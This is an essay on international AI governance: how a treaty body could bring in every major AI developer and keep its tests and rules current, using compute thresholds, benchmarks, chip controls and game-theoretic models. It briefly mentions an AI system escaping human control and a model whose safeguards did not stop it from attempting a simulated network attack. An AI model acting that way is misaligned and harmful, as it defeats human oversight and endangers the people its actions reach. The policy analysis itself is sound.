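# How an international AI governance body can secure full participation and keep its technical knowledge current

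## What the two requirements are and where they come from

An international AI governance body is an institution through which states set, monitor or advise on rules for advanced AI. A few advisory bodies already exist. The UN General Assembly has created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). No worldwide body can yet inspect an AI company or order it to stop a project. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, as Euronews reported in *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

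An international AI governance body can fail because a major developer is outside it or because its technical knowledge is out of date. Suppose that six companies can train the most capable AI systems, and that a treaty obliges five of them to halt any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The sixth company's government never joined, so that company builds the dangerous model anyway. The other five have lost business without preventing it, which gives their governments a reason to leave. Now suppose that the treaty covers all six companies, but its tests date from two years earlier, when AI systems mostly answered questions. The companies' new systems plan and run experiments by themselves. Every model passes, and the inspectors learn very little from the results.

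The second failure can happen quickly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, the computing for a model that costs $100 million today would cost about $10 million in two years and $1 million in four. More organisations would then be able to build it under a treaty whose text had not changed.

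The first requirement is full participation, which means that every major developer falls under the body's rules and follows them. A major developer is any company or state project able to build AI systems at or close to the most capable level of the day. The second requirement is current technical knowledge, which means that the body's staff understand the systems developers are building now, its assessments cover those systems, and its rules fit them. The requirement includes rules because even excellent staff may have to apply rules they know are outdated.

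Full participation and current technical knowledge depend on each other. The body can't determine who has to take part without knowing who can build what. Developers hold most of that knowledge, so if one doesn't take part, the body's staff can find out less.

Participation by states is separate from participation by companies. A treaty binds governments, and it reaches a company only through the law of a country where the company has its headquarters, data centres or customers. A government can therefore join while its leading company ignores the rules, and a company can volunteer for inspections while its government stays out. Buy-in here means joining, accepting the rules and acting on them, and a holdout is a state or company that stays outside and whose participation matters. For example, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and a co-founder of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models,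 were due to brief the UN Security Council in September 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities*. All fifteen members of the Council are states, so the executives could inform it but had no vote and took on no duties by speaking.

As of December 2026, there are few major AI developers. The American companies Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) and Google (Gemini 4) offer the strongest public models. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies and are some months behind. A governance body that lacks either the United States or China would therefore leave out important developers. The leading laboratories also have stronger models than they have released, so an overseer that studies only public products starts with outdated knowledge.

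### How a treaty binds a state

Most proposals for a body with real powers assume a treaty, a written agreement that binds states under international law. Governments negotiate a text and their representatives sign it. Signing shows that a state intends to join, but does not usually oblige it to carry out the treaty. A state takes on that obligation by ratifying the treaty, which is its formal consent and in many countries needs a vote in parliament. A state that missed the signing can accede later, with the same effect as ratifying. States that have ratified or acceded are called parties. The treaty enters into force, and starts to bind them, once as many states have ratified it as the text requires.

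Problems occur at each of these steps. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of five international security agreements for lessons about AI, provides examples. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 but did not enter into force until March 1975. Wasil and colleagues counted 187 parties and four states that had signed but not ratified it. START II, a treaty to cut American and Russian nuclear arsenals, never entered into force.

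Once a treaty is in force, the parties meet to make decisions and a permanent staff, the secretariat, does the daily work. Secretariats differ widely. The Biological Weapons Convention has a support unit of three full-time employees, who handle paperwork. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a technical secretariat with inspectors, and a party cannot refuse a "challenge inspection" requested by another party.

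Voting rules matter as much as staff. Under a consensus rule, one member's objection blocks a decision. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary scheme through which states coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military uses), makes all its decisions by consensus. Wasil and colleagues recount that Russia has used its membership to impede updates to the control lists, and other members have had to create their own controls outside the arrangement. They have no formal way to expel Russia, and some members would oppose expelling it. The two requirements conflict in this case, because a member's participation keeps the rules from staying current. The OPCW's Executive Council, by contrast, takes most of its decisions by a two-thirds majority.

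Finally, states sometimes withdraw from treaties, which commonly allow it after notice, or stop cooperating while remaining parties. Russia halted inspections under New START, the successor treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February. Russia and the United States both said they would keep to the numerical limits, but neither could check the other as before. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which was never a ratified treaty, broke down more slowly. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran at first kept complying, then reduced its compliance as American sanctions tightened.

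States ordinarily have to ratify amendments to a treaty's text, so a technical number in the text is hard to keep up to date.

### What the body would do, and which jobs need everyone

How much a developer's absence weakens an international body depends on what the body does. Ho and colleagues list eight functions that an international institution could perform. Four concern research and its spread: conducting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI (the most advanced systems), and giving countries access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. The paper groups these eight functions into four possible institutions: an expert commission, a standard-setting organisation that might also monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access, and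 a joint safety research project.

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions and sorts them more finely, into seven models. The right-hand column below is inferred from what each model has to accomplish.

| Model | Precedents | If one major developer stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Still useful, with poorer data |
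| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | OECD, G7, G20 | Works among members |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization, Financial Action Task Force | Works if outsiders have reasons to copy the standards |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), OPCW | Fails at its main purpose |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | May miss accidents at the absent developer |
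| International joint research | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Works, unless the project is supposed to be the only one |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Works while some developer supplies the technology |

Advice depends least on full participation. The IPCC assessment that Ho and colleagues cite had 234 authors from 66 states and drew on 14,000 papers. A panel on AI could likewise publish a useful report even if a government or a company did not take part. But it would be at a disadvantage compared with the IPCC. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, in a proposal that Maas and Villalobos discuss, point out that climate scientists have rich data and well-understood mechanisms, whereas researchers on digital technologies often cannot get the data.

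Joint research does not need every state either, since a group of willing states can share a laboratory. The exception is a project that claims a monopoly, such as Miotti's proposed Multilateral AGI Consortium, which would run the world's only advanced AI facility under a moratorium on larger training runs anywhere else. A few governments could build the facility, but all governments would need to join the moratorium.

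Standards fall in between. Many states that are not full members of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, adopt its standards because they see doing so as in their interest. It is unclear whether AI standards would spread this way, since a developer may gain more from ignoring a safety rule than a bank gains from ignoring a reporting rule.

Enforcing a limit on dangerous systems is the job that needs every major developer to take part. The limit is meant to stop anyone from building such systems, and one capable developer outside it can defeat that purpose. That developer's absence also puts pressure on the members to keep up. Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and his counterpart at Google DeepMind both said in the first half of 2026 that a slower pace would be safer but that they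 could not slow down unilaterally. Both men have an interest in saying so, but a body that lacked a major developer would be asking its members to do what they described, which is to slow down without assurance that a competitor will too.

### From an "IAEA for AI" to the proposals of 2026

The best-known proposal for an enforcing body is modelled on the IAEA, the agency founded in 1957 that promotes civil nuclear energy and inspects nuclear facilities to verify that states are not building weapons. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for AI systems far more capable than people. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model).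 It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits.

The phrase "any effort" is the entire participation requirement, and the three men only sketched how to meet it. Companies would first adopt parts of the regime voluntarily, and individual countries would then introduce their own rules. The three men did not explain what would bring in a country that preferred to wait.

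Ho and colleagues identified both requirements as problems the same year. They doubted that international standard-setting, which tends to be slow, could keep pace with frontier AI, and they asked what would induce states to take part. They also noted that the two requirements conflict, because a wider membership brings in more perspectives but slows decisions. They suggested that small groups of leading states might have to deal with urgent risks first, working with faster expert bodies, but conceded that such groups could find it harder to enlist other countries later.

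Wasil and colleagues tested these worries against case studies of past international agreements. On participation, they found that agreements commonly offer members benefits, such as the IAEA's support for peaceful nuclear energy and the OPCW's support for peaceful chemistry. Agreements also tend to give extra weight to states with advanced capabilities, which hold 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's Board of Governors. On knowledge, they found that New START had struggled with hypersonic weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention with synthetic biology, as these technologies emerged. They concluded that an AI body would need strong technical staff of its own, and suspected that good engineers would want a more inspiring mission than policing.

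Five agreements are too few to show that benefits or expertise cause success. One of them, the Biological Weapons Convention, does show that a state can join an agreement and still violate it. The Soviet Union belonged to the convention and from 1973 to 1991 ran Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 employees. The convention had no means of verification, and the outside world learned of the programme from defectors.

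By 2026 the proposals had grown more ambitious. OpenAI was now suggesting a US-led body with China as a member (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*, 2026), and its *Built for broad benefit* called for coordinated action that would include slowing frontier development when needed. The World Internet Conference programme, whose leaders come from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, would put the United Nations at the centre instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, goes furthest, proposing to halt dangerous advances in capability while preserving access to current, safe applications.

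A body that can slow or stop development depends much more on full participation than one that inspects and reports. It also needs better technical knowledge, because someone has to decide which advances are dangerous.

### The nuclear comparison and its critics

In September 2026 a candidate for UN Secretary-General called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). Two months earlier Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, had opposed global control of AI in an interview (RIA Novosti, *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, 2026). Scholars disagree along similar lines. Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress the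 model's limits.

One objection to an IAEA for AI is that AI is intangible. Nuclear inspectors account for physical material, whereas an AI model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy made a version of this argument to Lenta.ru in October 2026, calling such a body unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026). Stewart, one of the critics whom Maas and Villalobos cite, would instead copy the IAEA's advisory missions, in which outside experts assess how well a country has prepared its nuclear regulation.

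Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, replies that building a frontier model is a very physical process. It takes huge data centres full of advanced chips, and many steps in the supply chain for those chips have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control. He projects that the largest training run possible by 2030 would draw 5 gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people. Oversight could then focus on five to ten very large companies.

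Belfield acknowledges that the case weakens if developers find much more efficient algorithms or learn to spread training across many sites. Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviews, note that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that the release of a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel. So the reply works for the training of new models but does little about copies of old ones. This is a large exception because open-weight models are only months behind the best.

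Critics also say that states disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hiroshima showed what a nuclear weapon does, and AI has had no such event. Governments have gone some way towards a common view. At the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, more than twenty of them, including the United States and China, acknowledged risks from misuse and from systems that do not act as intended, but their declaration set no limits on anyone.

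Nuclear history suggests that agreement about the danger would not have been enough anyway. In 1946, a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed in the Baruch Plan that an international authority take over all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other. Governments may therefore be able to agree on limits to AI without sharing one view of the risk, but a rival will probably refuse terms that keep it in second place, however much it fears the technology.

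The objection that AI develops faster than international institutions is harder to answer. The IAEA was founded in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took on its leading role in non-proliferation with the 1968 treaty, and gained stronger verification powers only in 1997, through the Additional Protocol. The basic physics of a bomb did not change in those forty years. In AI, Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that the frontier models of a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. Belfield, who wants an IAEA for AI and thinks the first steps have been taken, expects that building it may take years or decades.

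## Which developers have to take part, and what one absentee costs

A body that limits dangerous AI has to know which developers to cover. If it defines major developers as those at or near the frontier, it still has to decide how to measure their ability and how near the frontier they must be. Regulators and researchers use training compute, tests of the models, or control of advanced chips, and each measure produces a different list of developers.

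### Drawing up the list

Training compute is the easiest measure to write into a rule. A company knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, but people often learn what a model can do only after training or even release, as Belfield points out. In 2024 he described 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Scher and colleagues propose prohibiting training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitoring it from 10²².

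The choice between these lines decides which companies are on the list. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes estimates of training compute next to an overall capability score:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
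| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba, September 2025) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 145 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek, December 2025) | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI, January 2026) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

A training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP covers only Grok 4. A threshold of 10²⁵ also covers GPT-4, which is long obsolete, but misses the DeepSeek and Moonshot models, which score about 20 points higher than GPT-4. A threshold of 10²⁴ covers all six models. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, slightly exceeded Grok 4's score half a year later with roughly 85 times less computing. Epoch AI labels its figures for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative, but even a threefold error would leave that ratio near 30. Epoch AI has no compute estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, two of the strongest models of spring 2026, so a body using this measure would need companies to report their own figures.

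Capability tests come closer to measuring what the body cares about, but the list then depends on which tests are used. In April 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, including two that it had reason to think no developer had trained on. On public tests the model nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scoring 90% against 96% on graduate-level science questions and 97% against 100% on a mathematics contest. On the two held-out tests it fell far behind, scoring 46% against 79% on abstract puzzles and 44% against 78% on translating software between programming languages. The model was about two months behind the American leaders by DeepSeek's own figures and about eight months behind by CAISI's. CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the answer, though it committed to its tests before seeing the results.

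A developer's rank can change quickly even on a single index. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 came within three points of the leader, Claude Fable 5, on the Artificial Analysis (2026) index. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (Qi Ruifeng, 2026) reports that by December Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro stood twelfth, with 47 points against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held essentially all of the top ten places. Part of the drop occurred because Artificial Analysis revised the index in late October, adding harder reasoning, real software engineering and more non-public questions. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version. A treaty that covered the makers of the ten best models would therefore have released Moonshot from its duties because a private company revised a test.

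A worse problem with ranking is that a company can trail the leaders and still have a dangerous model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so this is evidence only about small, badly protected organisations. The existence of a better hacking model elsewhere does not make these organisations any safer. The body therefore needs to use fixed danger levels for the harms it already understands, and distance from the frontier for harms nobody has encountered yet.

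Control of chips gives a third list. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance (GPUs are the chips that do most AI training) and China about 15%, according to 2025 data that Gomes cites. This measure works well for identifying states and data centre owners but poorly for identifying the companies that rent from them. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, notes in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* that Chinese companies can easily rent GPUs outside China.

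Chips provide early warning, because a developer has to assemble them before it can train anything. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest build of a frontier data centre so far took around four months and that the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale one would take twelve. The measures probably work best in sequence, with chip purchases and rentals showing which developers may soon have to take part, a compute threshold triggering a duty to report, and tests determining whether a developer belongs on the list.

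### How far behind the others are

The length of the list also depends on how far the leaders are ahead of everyone else. Since 2023, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index has been American. Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. Finke bases his analysis on the seven-month figure.

Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed models by four months on average, by Epoch AI's measure. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so the Chinese lag in 2026 can't have been much longer than four months on the same index, and the seven-month average for Chinese models must include wider gaps from earlier years. On hacking tasks, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that two Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four and five months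 before them. In 2025 it had measured lags of six to ten months.

Other published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models are harder to reconcile. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the two countries' top models 2.7% apart in performance. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3% in October. Kimi K3's release in July upset estimates of six to twelve months, which Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described as comfortable. In Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026), analysts said the gap could shrink to weeks.

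Some of this disagreement comes from how the gap is calculated. A percentage gap in scores shrinks on easy tests, where every good model scores near the top, and it can't be converted into time at a fixed rate. A gap in months is also ambiguous, because companies release models at intervals. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 today, and American companies released a model scoring 148 ten months ago and one scoring 153 five months ago. The lag is ten months counting from the model just below, five counting from the model just above, and eight using a straight line between them. The commentator scaling01 sets out these options in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers fitted lines.

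The mid-2026 evidence reasonably supports a gap of four to eight months, which may have widened since. Qi, who runs an AI start-up, suggests two reasons. American companies are working harder to stop rivals from training on their models' outputs, a practice called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic said that teams linked to three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. American companies also use their best models to speed up research on the next ones, so being ahead may help them get further ahead. Qi concedes that nobody has shown a lasting structural gap yet.

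Even if the second-place country were a year behind, the body would have little time, since the Biological Weapons Convention took three years to enter into force. If that country can reach today's frontier before a treaty can bring it in, a limit that excludes it will stop working in practice.

### Why the list has to be redrawn

The computing used at the frontier keeps growing, while the computing needed to reach any fixed level of ability below it falls. In Epoch AI's figures above, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat GPT-4 by 20 points with a fifth of the computing. A single compute threshold therefore can't both cover only the handful of leading developers and keep anyone from building a system with a particular dangerous ability. The first purpose requires raising the threshold, which Belfield says governments intend to do, and the second requires lowering it, because less computing is enough each year.

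Scher and colleagues want to stop a particular level of capability. They accept that a model trained at their limit when an agreement takes effect may be much more capable than one trained at that limit today, so they would let the parties change the thresholds after signing. They would also restrict research into better algorithms, because it allows more capable models to be trained within a fixed threshold. Their list of who must take part is therefore long. It covers anyone with more than 16 top-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility, which includes thousands of organisations that are not major developers.

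Important AI developers can emerge unexpectedly. A list based on sales would have left out Z.ai, a Beijing company with revenue of $105 million in 2025. Yet in July 2026 CAISI (2026) judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had probably been the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release.

An annual review of which developers must take part is too slow. Open-weight models are four months behind the frontier and a data centre takes four months to build, so a developer could go from irrelevant to necessary between two reviews. A roughly quarterly review would fit these figures better, with an extra one whenever a large chip purchase or a surprising test result is reported.

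### How an absentee undoes the others' work

If the list is right but one developer on it refuses to join, the most direct consequence is leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to places or firms the rules do not reach. Belfield worries that a country could set itself up as a "compute haven" and host training runs that other countries forbid. Customers can leave too. Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users towards offshore providers and towards models they run on their own machines, where nobody can see what they do.

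He supports this with the record of American chip export controls. By December 2025 the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that used falsified shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips in about eight months. At the price Scher and colleagues give, that sum would buy around 5,000 chips. Running at ordinary efficiency, they could do the training computation for Kimi K2.5 in roughly five or six weeks. Belfield considered smuggling small and insignificant when he wrote in 2024, and it probably still is as a share of the world's chips, but that share doesn't show whether the smuggled chips are enough to train a single dangerous model.

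Gomes's evidence shows that leakage happens, but not how much of the restricted activity moves. A bank robber who finds one branch locked may try another or go home. For AI, the share that moves presumably depends on the capability gap between the absentee's product and the restricted ones, since a customer loses little by switching to a supplier four months behind.

An absentee also puts pressure on members to cut safety work, because their lead over the absentee limits how long they can spend on it without falling behind. With a seven-month lead, members can spend three extra months testing a model and still release it first, but with a two-month lead they can't. A pause also uses up the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere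 would probably gain them a couple of years. After that, members have to choose between resuming and falling behind.

The treaty may give signatories a way to resume development. Finke imagines that the NATO states and China have signed an agreement, and that a state outside it obtains enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit and begins to build a data centre. He would let parties withdraw after extraordinary events on four months' notice, so that they could leave in time to stay ahead. He also thinks that an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories could count as a "fundamental change of circumstances", which international law in some cases accepts as a ground for ending a treaty. His proposal makes it safer for states to sign, but it also means that one determined outsider could dissolve the agreement without violating anything.

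The third consequence is harm that crosses borders. A company outside the body keeps all the profit from a risky release, while people everywhere share the damage if someone uses the model for a cyberattack or to make a pathogen. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that a closed laboratory can patch a model after someone breaks its safeguards, but nobody can recall open weights. Persuading the company to join a year later would not remove the copies already in circulation.

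### Which risks depend on the weakest participant

These effects matter more for some risks than for others. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), sorts global public goods by whose effort determines the result. Some depend on everyone's total effort. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from, so a country that does nothing weakens the result in proportion to its emissions. Others depend on the weakest participant. Smallpox could return to every country as long as it survived in one, so eradication depended on ending the last natural outbreak, in Somalia in 1977. Still others depend on the single best effort. If one country deflects an asteroid, every country is safe, even if the others did nothing to help.

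AI risks fall under all three headings. Fraud, spam and routine cybercrime depend on total effort. If developers with four-fifths of the market block scammers, there will be fewer scams, though the drop will be less than four-fifths if scammers switch to other developers. The release of a model that can guide an amateur through making a pandemic pathogen, or the creation of a system that escapes human control, depends on the weakest participant. One such model is enough, and everyone else's precautions do not make it less dangerous. This is why Scher and colleagues insist that a halt must extend to all countries.

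Only one group needs to find a reliable way to control powerful AI systems, provided that it publishes the method. The same is true of developing a vaccine, or a tool that repairs vulnerable software. If a developer doesn't take part in the search, the others lose only what it might have contributed. But each developer still has to apply the method, because one that ignores a proven safety method is as dangerous as it was before.

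Barrett's weakest-participant category fits the most serious AI risks imperfectly. In a pure weakest-participant problem, four careful countries and one careless one are no better off than five careless ones. With AI accidents, each careless developer adds a separate chance of disaster, so having fewer of them lowers the overall risk even if some remain.

### Five developers, with invented numbers

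Suppose, using invented numbers, that five developers each have an independent 10% chance per year of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is then 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). If four of them join a body whose rules cut each member's risk to 1%, and the fifth stays at 10%, the overall chance falls to 13.5%. If the fifth joins as well, it falls to 4.9%.

Going from no members to four lowers the risk from 41% to 13.5%. That is about 27 of the 36 percentage points that full participation would remove, so an agreement is valuable even without every developer.

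However, the absentee now accounts for most of the remaining danger. Its individual risk is 10 percentage points, while those of the four members add up to 4. If the members halved their own risk again, the total would drop only to about 12%. Once most developers have joined, effort spent on recruiting the last one reduces the total risk far more than stricter rules for the rest.

The calculation assumes that the absentee's refusal doesn't change how anyone else behaves, but leakage and competitive pressure would both change it. If risky projects move to the absentee and double its yearly risk to 20%, the total rises to 23%. If the members also cut corners to keep up, and each runs a 3% risk instead of 1%, the total rises to 29%. More than half of the benefit of four members joining is then lost, even though all four are still members.

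The risk that remains under partial participation also accumulates over time. A yearly risk of 13.5% gives a 77% chance of at least one disaster within ten years, and a yearly risk of 4.9% gives a 40% chance. If people can recover and learn from the disaster, the lower yearly risk is a clear gain. If the disaster is irreversible, participation by four members out of five mostly delays it. That delay may be very valuable if somebody uses it to find a better safety method.

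The 41% figure also simplifies by treating the developers' risks as independent. Developers copy one another's techniques, so a flaw in one company's system may exist in all of them. Shared flaws make disasters more likely to happen together, which brings the 41% down towards 10%. How much the fifth developer's absence matters then depends on whether its system has the same flaw.

### When a leader gains by joining

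The illustration assumes that the absentee refuses to take part. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) ask when a state would rationally refuse. They study a proposed security processor, attached to AI chips, that could prove to outsiders how the chips have been used. An appendix uses a simple game to model whether an agreement that relied on such chips would last.

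Two powers have agreed to limit AI. Each can keep the agreement or secretly break it, and once the other side detects a violation, both race without restrictions. Four quantities describe the situation:

- U(C) is the value to each power of keeping the agreement, which the model sets at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race, so that 1.5 means half as good again as the agreement.
- P(doom) is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe for both.
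- P(W | D) is the probability that the power which breaks the agreement first goes on to win.

Losing the race is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. Breaking the agreement therefore has an expected value of U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D), and the agreement holds if that product is below 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for the value of winning and 10% for the chance of catastrophe. They support the 10% figure with a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They also expect a race to be more dangerous than the average future. With these values, the agreement holds as long as the first side to break it has less than a 74% chance of winning. Quick detection keeps that chance near one half, because the other side can respond before falling far behind.

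Deciding whether to join involves the same calculation, but the parties start from unequal positions. A leader has to consider its chance of winning if it never signs. Aarne and Petrie write that, given plausible values, joining may be better even for a leader with an 80% chance. At their own example values, however, staying out is slightly better. Multiplying the value of victory (1.5) by the chance of avoiding catastrophe (0.9) and the chance of winning (0.8) gives 1.08, compared with 1 under the agreement. The leader would join if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%, or valued victory below about 1.39. The decision therefore depends on small differences in quantities that no government can measure, which may be why officials with the same intelligence reports disagree about it.

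On the same numbers, the laggard has a 20% chance of winning, so a race is worth 0.27 to it and an agreement is worth 1. Aarne and Petrie conclude that a laggard could offer concessions to a reluctant leader. In this example, it would have to make the agreement worth a little over 1.08 to the leader, and it has 0.73 to gain, so there is plenty of room for a bargain if the two sides value the concessions similarly. There is this much room only while the leader is moderately afraid of catastrophe. If victory is worth 2 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a leader with an 80% chance of winning expects 1.44 from racing, and the concessions needed to get it to sign grow more than fivefold.

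A country that pulls further ahead has less reason to join, unless its fear of catastrophe grows with its lead. If Qi is right that the American lead has begun to reinforce itself, the United States would become harder to recruit over time. China may also hold back if it is catching up, because a country that expects to be level in a year may prefer to wait and negotiate as an equal.

Aarne and Petrie admit that some of the model's conclusions are too convenient. If P(doom) exceeds 1 − 1/U(W), which is one in three when victory is worth 1.5, the formula implies that no lead is large enough to make racing worthwhile. In reality, a leader certain of winning could give up part of its lead to proceed more carefully. States would also rather lose to a rival than see everybody killed, and accounting for that preference makes racing more attractive than it is in the model. Violations also vary in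 severity, from a refused inspection to a secret data centre, but the model includes only one kind.

The model's most important omission here is any developer other than the two powers, so it treats keeping the agreement as worth a risk-free 1. Suppose that an outsider still has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe while the two powers comply, and that the 10% risk in a race already includes it. Keeping the agreement is then worth 0.95, and the highest chance of winning at which it holds drops from 74% to 70%. The agreement is more fragile because the outsider makes it less valuable to its members. The model also treats each power as one decision-maker with one estimate of the danger, whereas a real power includes a government and several competing companies that may disagree about the prize and the risk.

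### Whether a small group could be enough

Belfield would object that people who worry about absentees overlook where the chips come from. The companies that dominate the supply chain for advanced AI chips are in the United States and four of its allies or partners (Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea). An agreement to control these chips needs the active participation of only those countries. Other countries don't have to agree, because they can't train frontier models without buying chips from members, and access to chips gives them a reason to accept the rules. A holdout can't rely on a stockpile either, because chips go out of date within a few years or even months, so a country that loses its supply soon falls behind.

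The argument is strong for most potential absentees. A government with no chip industry and no large data centres cannot become a compute haven if five countries decide to prevent it. Coordinating those five also requires much less diplomacy than a treaty among nearly two hundred states, and it builds on existing export controls.

Belfield recognises that China is the hard case, because it is the main target of those controls and home to the second-best developers. A domestic Chinese chip industry would undermine the controls, though he thought one was years if not decades away. More efficient training would also undermine them, and Kimi K3 is evidence of that. The Decoder quotes an observer who says that "a small lab with taste" can compress the computing a frontier model needs, even if it cannot afford to serve the model to customers. The December rankings support Belfield's view, since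 Chinese models have fallen back and Qi counts restricted access to chips among the causes. The record suggests that chip controls keep a determined country some months behind, but they have not stopped it from reaching similar capabilities later.

A delay of months may be enough for members to prepare defences against a new kind of cyberattack, but it does not prevent the eventual creation of a system that must never be built. Controlling a country's chip supply also produces less knowledge than having it as a member, because a country under export controls has no reason to let inspectors see what it is doing with the chips it has.

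Belfield's argument shows that "universal" participation need not include every state. The body can leave out those that would need longer to reach a dangerous level of capability than it would need to notice and respond. A poor country without data centres meets this condition today, but developers four to eight months behind the leaders probably do not, because the body would have only those months to notice a new project, win over a reluctant government and begin inspections. The condition also assumes that outsiders have to build their own systems. If anyone, member or not, publishes the weights of a dangerous model, outsiders can simply download it, and the body would then need the participation of everyone with enough chips to run it.

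## Starting with a few members or with everyone

A limit on dangerous AI would need only a few governments in order to work, and most of the others could join later without much loss. But states that join later usually have to accept the rules that the first members wrote. Negotiators could invite every state at the outset, start with a club of selected members who get benefits that outsiders do not, or wait for the United States and China to make a deal that other states then join.

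### Everyone from the start

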